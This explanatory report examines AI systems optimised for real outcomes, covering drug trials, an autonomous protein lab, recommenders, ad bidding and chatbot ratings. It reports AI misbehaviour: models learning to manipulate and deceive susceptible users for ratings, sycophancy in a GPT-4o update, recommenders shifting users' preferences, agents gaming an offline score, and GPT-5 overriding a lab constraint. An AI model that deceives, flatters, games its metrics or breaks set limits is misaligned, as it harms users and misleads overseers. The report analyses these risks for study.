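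The 98.4 ml is the change since the start of the trial, although the review that warns about the timeline describes it as the gain over the placebo. The gain over the placebo is 98.4 + 20.3 = 118.7 ml. The uncertainty ranges published for the two groups imply a 95% range for this difference of roughly −10 to 250 ml, before any adjustment for testing three doses. Another review, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 ml. The trial is therefore compatible with a large benefit and with none. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* adds that the data on patients' quality of life were largely inconclusive.

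In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had taken the drug in a phase 3 trial. The company plans to treat 320 patients at 47 centres in China for 52 weeks. The main endpoint is how fast forced vital capacity declines over the year, which is closer to what patients want than a 12-week change but is still a proxy for living longer and breathing more easily. A secondary endpoint is the time until the disease gets measurably worse. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3 if all goes well, so nobody will know until about 2030 whether the software made good choices around a decade earlier.

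Companies buy such work sooner than that. Insilico reported revenue of about $106 million for the first half of 2026, which it attributed to deals with partners such as Eli Lilly and Takeda. It values the deals it has announced in 2026 at about $7.3 billion, though such totals normally include payments due only if a drug passes later stages. So the partners pay partly for a deliverable and partly for results. The company also uses software to predict the outcomes of its own trials, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026).

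### Other drugs that began with AI

Insilico calls its trial the first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. Other drugs are further ahead if AI drugs include those designed with software that combines physics simulations with machine learning. One of these is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, which Takeda reported in December 2025 had succeeded in two phase 3 trials.

Other candidates have failed in trials, as conventional drugs often do. Recursion, a company that uses machine learning to read images of cells, tested a drug called REC-994 for a disease of the brain's blood vessels. After a year, scans suggested the lesions were shrinking at the higher dose. Longer follow-up didn't confirm the trend, and the company dropped the drug in 2025.

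In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) found that, across the industry, 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1 succeeded, well above the usual rate, as did four of the ten that had completed phase 2. If these rates held and the later stages stayed as they were, the overall chance of approval would rise from 7.9% to about 18%. But four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, so AI-discovered drugs may have no advantage in phase 2. We would expect this pattern if AI had become good at the properties that chemists can measure early, such as toxicity and how the body absorbs a drug, but had not yet improved much on the choice of target.

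### A loop on the laboratory bench

A trial in patients takes years, but some laboratory experiments give a result the next day, so a system can propose an experiment, see the result and propose another. The most detailed example comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs robotic laboratories. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how they used GPT-5 to lower the cost of making a test protein that glows green. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes protein without living cells by mixing the contents of broken-up bacteria with DNA and other ingredients.

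Each round of the loop went as follows:

1. GPT-5 wrote a plan for a plastic plate with 384 small wells. A plate held 78 different recipes, each in four wells, along with samples for comparison.
2. A checking program rejected any plan that the robots couldn't carry out.
3. Robots mixed the ingredients and left most plates at 30°C for 20 hours.
4. An instrument measured how brightly each well glowed, and software converted the brightness into grams of protein per litre.
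5. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on what it thought they meant and designed the next plates.

Over six rounds in six months, the system tested 29,527 recipes. The score was the cost per gram:

cost per gram = cost of a litre of mixture / grams of protein per litre

The best earlier recipe cost $1,676 a litre and yielded 2.4 grams per litre, or $698 a gram. The best new recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre at $422 a gram, which implies a cost of about $1,283 a litre. The cost per gram fell by 40% because the yield rose by 27% and the mixture became cheaper.

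Only part of this was due to GPT-5. Ingredients other than the bacterial extract and the DNA account for only about $65 of the $393 saved on each litre. The rest came from using less extract and less DNA, which the standard protocol fixed at the same amounts in every well. The model found recipes that yielded more from those smaller amounts, but it had help. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff switched to a different DNA design and improved the extract, and the researchers gave the model internet access and the paper describing the earlier record. The largest improvement followed, and the experiment can't separate the causes.

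The loop also optimised a stand-in for the final measure. Most tests took place in the tiny wells, but the record was for 2-millilitre tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture. Staff retested promising recipes in tubes by hand. Of the six finalists, the cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield in the wells. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one system. When the researchers tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, only six appeared in amounts large enough to see with a standard test.

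The study also compares, on a small scale, foresight scores with measured results. In the first three rounds, another language model, playing a senior scientist, criticised and scored each design, and the researchers used the scores to choose which plates to run. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores. In the next two rounds, the researchers chose among valid designs at random, and costs still fell. Smith and colleagues don't claim to have settled whether the scores helped, since too much else changed between rounds. But when a test takes a day and costs little, a judge's forecast has to be very accurate to be useful.

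### When the instruments misjudge

The results of an automated laboratory are only as reliable as its measurements. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues, in a Berkeley-led team, described in *Nature* the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making new solid materials. Software chose target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable and proposed recipes based on the scientific literature. Robots mixed and heated powders, and an X-ray instrument measured the product. Other software used the X-ray pattern to judge whether more than half of the powder was the target. If it wasn't, the system tried a different recipe. The team reported that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 novel compounds in 17 days.

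Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, checked the A-Lab's claimed successes by hand and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They argued that the software often fitted the X-ray patterns badly. The predictions also assumed that each element has its own place in the crystal, but similar metals can often share the same places at random. About two-thirds of the materials claimed as new were probably known mixtures of this kind. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley project, accepted that people could analyse the samples better than the software had, but defended the A-Lab as a demonstration of automated synthesis.

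If the critics are right, the A-Lab was successfully optimising for a faulty check, and more rounds would only have added more doubtful successes. Nothing suggests that the system was trying to deceive anyone. A chemist who looked at a few of the patterns could have found the fault, much as a software maintainer can spot a bug fix that passes the tests without fixing the bug.

Novelty is even harder to measure in a laboratory. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's statement that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A Copenhagen group then told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. An experiment can show that an enzyme works, but establishing who found it requires finding out what other researchers already knew and what information the model had been given.

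### Whether the bench is part of the world

OpenAI and Ginkgo's system works in a closed loop and its score comes from a physical event, but I think its objective is better described as being about an output than about the world. The output is the tested recipe, and a buyer can measure its cost per gram on arrival and accept or reject it. This description works as long as the score depends only on what happens in the well, the result arrives before anyone accepts the recipe, and the system can't do anything outside the laboratory. The bench is then like the sandbox in which a coding agent runs its tests.

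But physical sandboxes leak in ways that designers don't expect. Soares describes a 2002 experiment in which an algorithm tried out circuits on a real circuit board, looking for one that produced a steady oscillating signal. It found one that used the board's tracks as a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby machines. This wouldn't have been possible in a simulation containing only the features the researchers thought relevant. Something similar could happen with the glowing protein, since an ingredient that glows green by itself, as some vitamins do, would raise the reading without producing any protein. Ginkgo made this harder by limiting GPT-5 to an approved list of ingredients and including comparison samples on each plate.

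On one plate, GPT-5 overrode the required volume of a base ingredient to make room for others, and the wells ended up too full. Staff changed the checking program to prevent this from happening again. Only one other plate out of 480 was flawed, because of a mistake in converting units.

GPT-5 received these results as information, as the shop's adviser received the sales figures in the earlier example, and was not trained on them. But Smith and colleagues note that the laboratory produced enough data to support reinforcement learning. A model trained that way would learn whatever raised the reading, including ways to manipulate the instruments. Extending the loop to animals or patients would change its speed and also make the score depend on living things that the system could harm while learning.

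### A scientist that only proposes

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have scientific ability without being an agent. One part of the system would generate theories that could explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals about the world and no means of acting on it. Researchers could use it to propose theories and experiments, and developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates whether another system's planned action would cause harm. In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build such a system.

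Its answers are outputs in the sense used here, and the training objective is to give the right probabilities. To propose an experiment, the system needs a further score, and a natural one is how much the experiment is expected to teach:

expected gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the result

Suppose exactly one of four equally likely molecules binds to a protein. The uncertainty is 2 bits, where a bit is the information gained from answering one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Testing a single molecule gains 0.81 bits on average, because the molecule probably won't bind, which leaves three candidates. Testing two molecules mixed together gains a full bit, because either result leaves two candidates. The system can calculate these gains before running either test, so the score doesn't depend on what happens later.

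The objection is that choosing experiments is already a way of acting. A scientist who decides which experiments a laboratory runs has great influence over what it makes, and Yudkowsky argues that designing experiments means planning actions for their effects. GPT-5 wrote files listing volumes of liquid, and robots did the physical work. Connecting a Scientist AI to the same robots would take only a short program of the kind Tallinn described.

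Expected gain also doesn't account for how people get the information. Giving an untested drug to healthy people in rising doses would teach researchers more about its safety than giving it to mice, so a system that ranked experiments only by expected gain would put the human trial first. This is the same problem as Soares's kidnapping example, except that the system only proposes the experiment, and a person or an ethics committee can reject it. Subtler harms would be harder for readers to find, and a system that steered its readers would be even harder to catch. Bengio and colleagues hope to prevent steering by training the system only to estimate what is true, with no preference about what readers do next. Their paper proposes a design but doesn't test a trained system, so it can't show that training would produce a system without such preferences.

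People can only reject experiments they have read, and reading all 29,527 recipes in the protein study would take about 490 hours at one minute each. Ginkgo's staff instead approved the ingredients, volumes and robot procedures in advance, and let the model choose freely within them. This works when every combination of the permitted ingredients is harmless, as it presumably was for a few drops of protein mixture. A laboratory that synthesises new drugs can't assume this, because two safe ingredients can react to form a dangerous product, so somebody would also have to check the products.

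## Recommender systems and automated advertising

The protein laboratory waited most of a day for each reading, but a video site collects feedback from billions of viewers within minutes. Recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, and systems that place online advertisements are the oldest large commercial products trained on what people do in response. Their history shows which outcomes firms train on when they have plenty of data.

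### From clicks to an evening's viewing

A recommender trained to predict clicks favours misleading titles, because a click counts as a success even if the person leaves after ten seconds. YouTube began to favour watch time in 2012. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a later version of its recommender, in which one neural network picks a few hundred candidates from millions of videos and another ranks them.

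To make the ranker predict time instead of clicks, the engineers gave each click in the training data a weight equal to the time the person watched. Showings without a click each kept a weight of one. For a video shown N times and clicked k times, with watch times T(1) to T(k), the model then learns the odds

(T(1) + … + T(k)) / (N − k)

If clicks are rare, this is close to the average watch time per showing. Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each.

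| | Clicks | Average time watched | Click rate | Learned odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video with a shocking title | 100 | 1 minute | 10% | 100/900 = 0.11 |
| Useful lesson | 40 | 10 minutes | 4% | 400/960 = 0.42 |

A click predictor ranks the shocking video first, and the watch-time model ranks the lesson first.

Both models still score each recommendation separately. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how YouTube used reinforcement learning to give a recommendation credit for what the user did over the following 4 to 10 hours. A video that starts a long evening of viewing could therefore score higher than a longer video after which people leave.

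The system couldn't try out millions of videos on real people, so it learned from records of what earlier recommenders had shown. This causes a bias towards whatever those recommenders favoured. In one of the researchers' simulations, ten videos were worth 1 to 10 points, and the old system showed the worst video ten times as often as the best. A learner that ignored this would pick the middling videos most often and the best one only 4.5% of the time. The correction multiplies the weight of each recorded choice by

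chance that the new system picks the video / chance that the old systems picked it

With this weight, the learner always picked the best video. On the live site, the correction raised the number of videos people viewed by 0.53% without significantly changing total watch time. A further correction for recommending several videos at once raised watch time by 0.85%.

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent account of YouTube's practice. The model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page still learns from a reward based on behaviour within a session. Engineers build that reward from roughly a hundred signals and combinations of signals, including watch time, survey answers and whether people return. They test each version on live traffic and keep the ones that improve the company's main measures, which take days or weeks to respond.

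AI agents built on Google's Gemini models now do much of this work. One agent proposes changes to the ranker, including new reward formulas, and another decides which to test on users. People supply the initial research idea and review the results. One of the agents' reward formulas raised a YouTube-wide measure by 0.05% (95% range 0.02% to 0.08%). An increase this small is detectable and worth pursuing only on a site with an enormous number of users.

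Other companies have moved more cautiously. *RecoMind* (2025), which describes a test on a video streaming platform, calls the switch to reinforcement learning costly and risky. Netflix's *GenRec* (2026) gives more weight in training to the kinds of viewing that past data link to long-term satisfaction. The company found this easier to deploy and maintain than full reinforcement learning.

### A reason to change the viewer

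A recommender scored on a month of viewing can do well by changing the viewer's tastes as well as by matching them, whereas one scored on a single video can only do well by matching the tastes the viewer already has.

Suppose a person watches one video a day for 30 days. They watch each cooking video for 10 minutes. They watch the first video about political outrage for 8 minutes, and each one increases the time they spend on the next by a minute, up to 20 minutes.

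| | Total minutes over 30 days | Minutes if tastes had stayed as they were on day one |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking every day | 300 | 300 |
| Outrage every day | 522 | 240 |

A recommender that looks one day ahead always shows cooking videos. Over five days the two choices tie at 50 minutes, and over any longer period outrage videos produce more watch time. To find this strategy, the system only has to learn from the records that people who watch outrage videos later watch more, which requires no concept of manipulation.

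Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, ran a larger version of this example with simulated users. They judged each recommender by how well its videos matched users' preferences as these changed, and by how well the same videos matched users' initial preferences.

| Recommender | Score by changing preferences | Score by initial preferences |
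|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender pushed users' tastes towards one part of the possible range, where their choices were more predictable. The penalised version also had to score well by users' initial preferences and by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. It got somewhat less engagement but left users' tastes much closer to what they would otherwise have been.

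The researchers deliberately set up the simulation so that a recommender would do better on its objective by changing users' preferences. The results therefore show that such changes can happen, but not how often they do. The short-sighted recommender also changed preferences, though less. A change of taste isn't necessarily harmful, because a system that gets someone interested in opera also scores badly when judged by their initial preferences.

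Keeping the horizon short may not remove a system's incentive to influence the future, because the way engineers select systems can bring that incentive back. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with a simple game. In each round an agent can cooperate or defect, and defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. Always cooperating earns 0 a round and always defecting earns −0.5. An agent trained only on its current reward should defect, and agents trained in the ordinary way did. The researchers then trained many agents in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents now learned to cooperate, although the reward was unchanged, because selection favoured agents whose earlier cooperation had raised their later rewards.

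They found the same effect in a toy news site, where showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic and bored readers visited less. Selecting between recommenders made predictions improve faster, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. Rotating the agents between copies of the environment, so that no agent benefited from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple game but not in the news site.

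YouTube's process has a similar structure. The ranker's objective covers one session, but the agents compare versions of the ranker on live results over a longer period. A version that made its test users more habitual viewers would win the comparison. This selection pressure is probably weaker than in the experiment, where selection acted repeatedly on the trained networks. Wang and colleagues report gains in engagement but not whether users' interests changed.

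Optimizing over a longer horizon can also help users. *Focusing on the Long-term*, a 2015 paper by Google researchers, reported that people who see poor advertisements learn to ignore advertisements in general. After measuring this effect, Google halved the number of advertisements on mobile searches, a change that short-term revenue alone would not have justified.

### What experiments on real feeds have found

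In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared what people engage with and what they say they want. About 800 Twitter users rated posts that the site's algorithm had chosen for them and the newest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of the newest posts. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political ones. The algorithm's engagement score was therefore a reasonable proxy for what people wanted on most subjects, but a poor one on politics.

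Evidence on whether feeds change people's opinions is mixed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Andrew Guess and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 23,000 Facebook users around the 2020 American election. For three months, some of them saw posts in chronological order instead of the algorithm's order. They spent much less time on the site, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

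In a seven-week experiment with nearly 5,000 users of X (formerly Twitter), Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved people's opinions on some issues in a conservative direction, while switching it off had no comparable effect. One reason was that the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was switched off. This might also explain the Facebook result, because users there had spent years with the algorithm before the experiment switched it off.

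Both experiments compare an algorithm with no algorithm, so neither shows that an algorithm changed people because doing so raised its score. Testing the theory would require comparing a short reward horizon with a long one on real users. Companies could run that test, but it would be hard for outsiders.

### Buying sales at a target price

Online advertising comes closest to a pure outcome objective, because the buyer specifies the result and the price. For example, a lamp shop might be willing to pay €40 in advertising for each sale.

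1. The shop enters the €40 target and adds code to its checkout page that reports each sale to the advertising company.
2. When somebody searches for lamps, the company holds an instant auction for the advertising space. The bidding system estimates the chance that this person will buy after clicking, using information such as the search words, the time and the device.
3. It bids the target multiplied by that chance. If the chance is 2%, it bids €0.80 for a click, and if the chance is 5%, it bids €2.
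4. In many auctions the winner pays less than it bid. If clicks cost 75% of the bids, each sale costs €30. The system then multiplies all its bids by a number above one and buys more clicks, until the average cost approaches €40.
5. The shop's reports show which clicks led to sales, and the system uses them to correct its estimates.

The system has so many reported sales to learn from that it hardly needs a judge's forecast. But reported sales are still a proxy for what the shop wants, which is sales that wouldn't have happened without the advertisement.

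| | Chance of buying without the advertisement | Chance after clicking | Bid | Cost per extra sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customer | 10% | 11% | €4.40 | €440 |
| Newcomer | 1% | 4% | €1.60 | €53 |

The last column assumes that the shop pays its full bid. The system bids most for the person the advertisement influences least, and its reports show that every sale cost exactly €40.

eBay found how large this error can be when it switched off some of its search advertising. According to Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, 99.5% of the clicks eBay had been buying on searches for its own name came through anyway, from the unpaid results. Its other search advertisements returned less than they cost. The study predates most automated bidding, but a bidder trained on reported sales would inherit the problem. Meta,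 which owns Facebook and Instagram, began offering advertisers a setting in 2025 that tries to count only the extra sales, so the proxy may be improving.

Meta also wants to automate the advertisement itself. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in May 2025 that a business would only need to state its objective and connect its bank account. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the next month that Meta aimed to fully automate advertising by the end of 2026, with the advertiser providing a product picture and a budget. In October 2025, Meta told investors that its end-to-end automated tools were handling advertising worth $60 billion a year. The plan was well advanced but incomplete, since advertisers could still supply their own pictures and text.

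This change matters more than one would expect from the amount of money involved. A bidding system can only choose a number, while a system that also writes advertisements and keeps the ones that sell can learn to make any claim that sells, including false ones. The advertiser could read each advertisement before it runs, but a system that makes hundreds of versions for different audiences saves the most money if nobody reads them.

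### Assistants trained on users' ratings

Chatbot companies can easily collect similar feedback through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' ratings, which had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the usual evaluations looked good and the users in a small live test seemed to like it.

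A thumbs-up is the user's judgment of an output when it is delivered, so this objective was about outputs. It failed even though it gave no credit for later events. Users are poor judges of advice that pleases them, especially when they asked because they didn't know the answer.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible user. Further safety training and filtering by an AI judge helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

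The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would respond this way. But it explains why average ratings and small live tests are weak protection, since a model that treats 98% of people well and exploits the rest still has an excellent average rating.

### How far the precedent reaches

Recommenders and advertising support part of the market argument that Branwen and others make. Firms voluntarily moved from optimizing judged quality to optimizing outcomes, and each step increased the measure they cared about. They moved where the outcome was easy to record, arrived quickly and could be traced to a particular recommendation or bid, none of which is true of a lawsuit or a drug trial. When an outcome doesn't meet these conditions, even firms with billions of users go back to proxies. *GenRec* uses estimates of long-term satisfaction because the real measure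 is noisy and slow, and YouTube's ranker still learns from one session.

These systems also give little support to the idea that training on outcomes produces wider goals. Nobody has reported a recommender that tried to acquire resources or stop engineers from replacing it. But this is weak evidence about more capable systems. A recommender can only order existing videos, and YouTube's 2018 model was just one of many that nominated candidates for a separate ranker. Such systems had no means of pursuing a wider goal and would have gained nothing from one within a few hours.

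The agents that now improve recommenders can do much more, because they write code and run experiments. In *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026), agents improved a Google model that picks candidates by telling the right item apart from others in the same batch of training examples. In one session the agents cut the batch from about 8,000 examples to 1,000. This raised the score because the model had fewer wrong answers to choose from, but its recommendations were no better. People noticed and reversed the change. In the main experiment, the agents' best model improved the offline score by 20% and raised user satisfaction in a live test by 3.77%. The live test measured the outcome, so it could be used to check whether a higher offline score was a real improvement or a trick.

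The firm also chose all of these measures. The score omits the interests of a viewer who wishes they had gone to bed and of an advertiser who pays for sales that would have happened anyway. Both can stop using the platform, but neither can change the score.

### Surveys, raters and their price

Companies have tried to restore human judgment to the scores their systems optimize. In AI Podcast Clips' *YouTube Algorithm Basics*, YouTube vice-president Cristos Goodrow explains that people may watch a video to the end and later wish they had read a book instead. YouTube therefore surveys viewers and uses their answers in its machine-learning system. *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that the company also added a measure called quality watch time after a series of scandals, but was still deciding what counted as quality.

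Survey answers are scarce. If a site asks about one view in 1,000 and a tenth of those asked reply, a video with 50,000 views gets 50,000 records of watch time but only five survey answers. The company has to train a model to predict the answers and rank videos by its predictions. These predictions are a new proxy, which depends on who replies.

Paid raters can judge things that viewers can't, such as whether a medical claim is true. In 2019 YouTube used raters' judgments to train a system that recommends fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules, such as those promoting miracle cures. By the end of the year it reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos when they were recommended from channels the viewers didn't subscribe to. But the raters covered a narrow category that YouTube said made up less than 1% of viewing. Judging everything on the site would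 cost far more, and people would disagree about most of it.

Ranking posts by what users say they want can also have side effects. When Milli and colleagues reordered posts this way, anger and hostility fell, but the feeds may have shown people more posts from their own political side.

The main drawback is usually lost engagement. Zuckerberg said in early 2018 that showing fewer viral videos had cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, roughly 5%. According to a 2020 report in *The New York Times*, Facebook also asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world and trained a model to demote the bad ones. People saw fewer of them but opened Facebook less often. The company then adopted a weaker version that didn't reduce visits.
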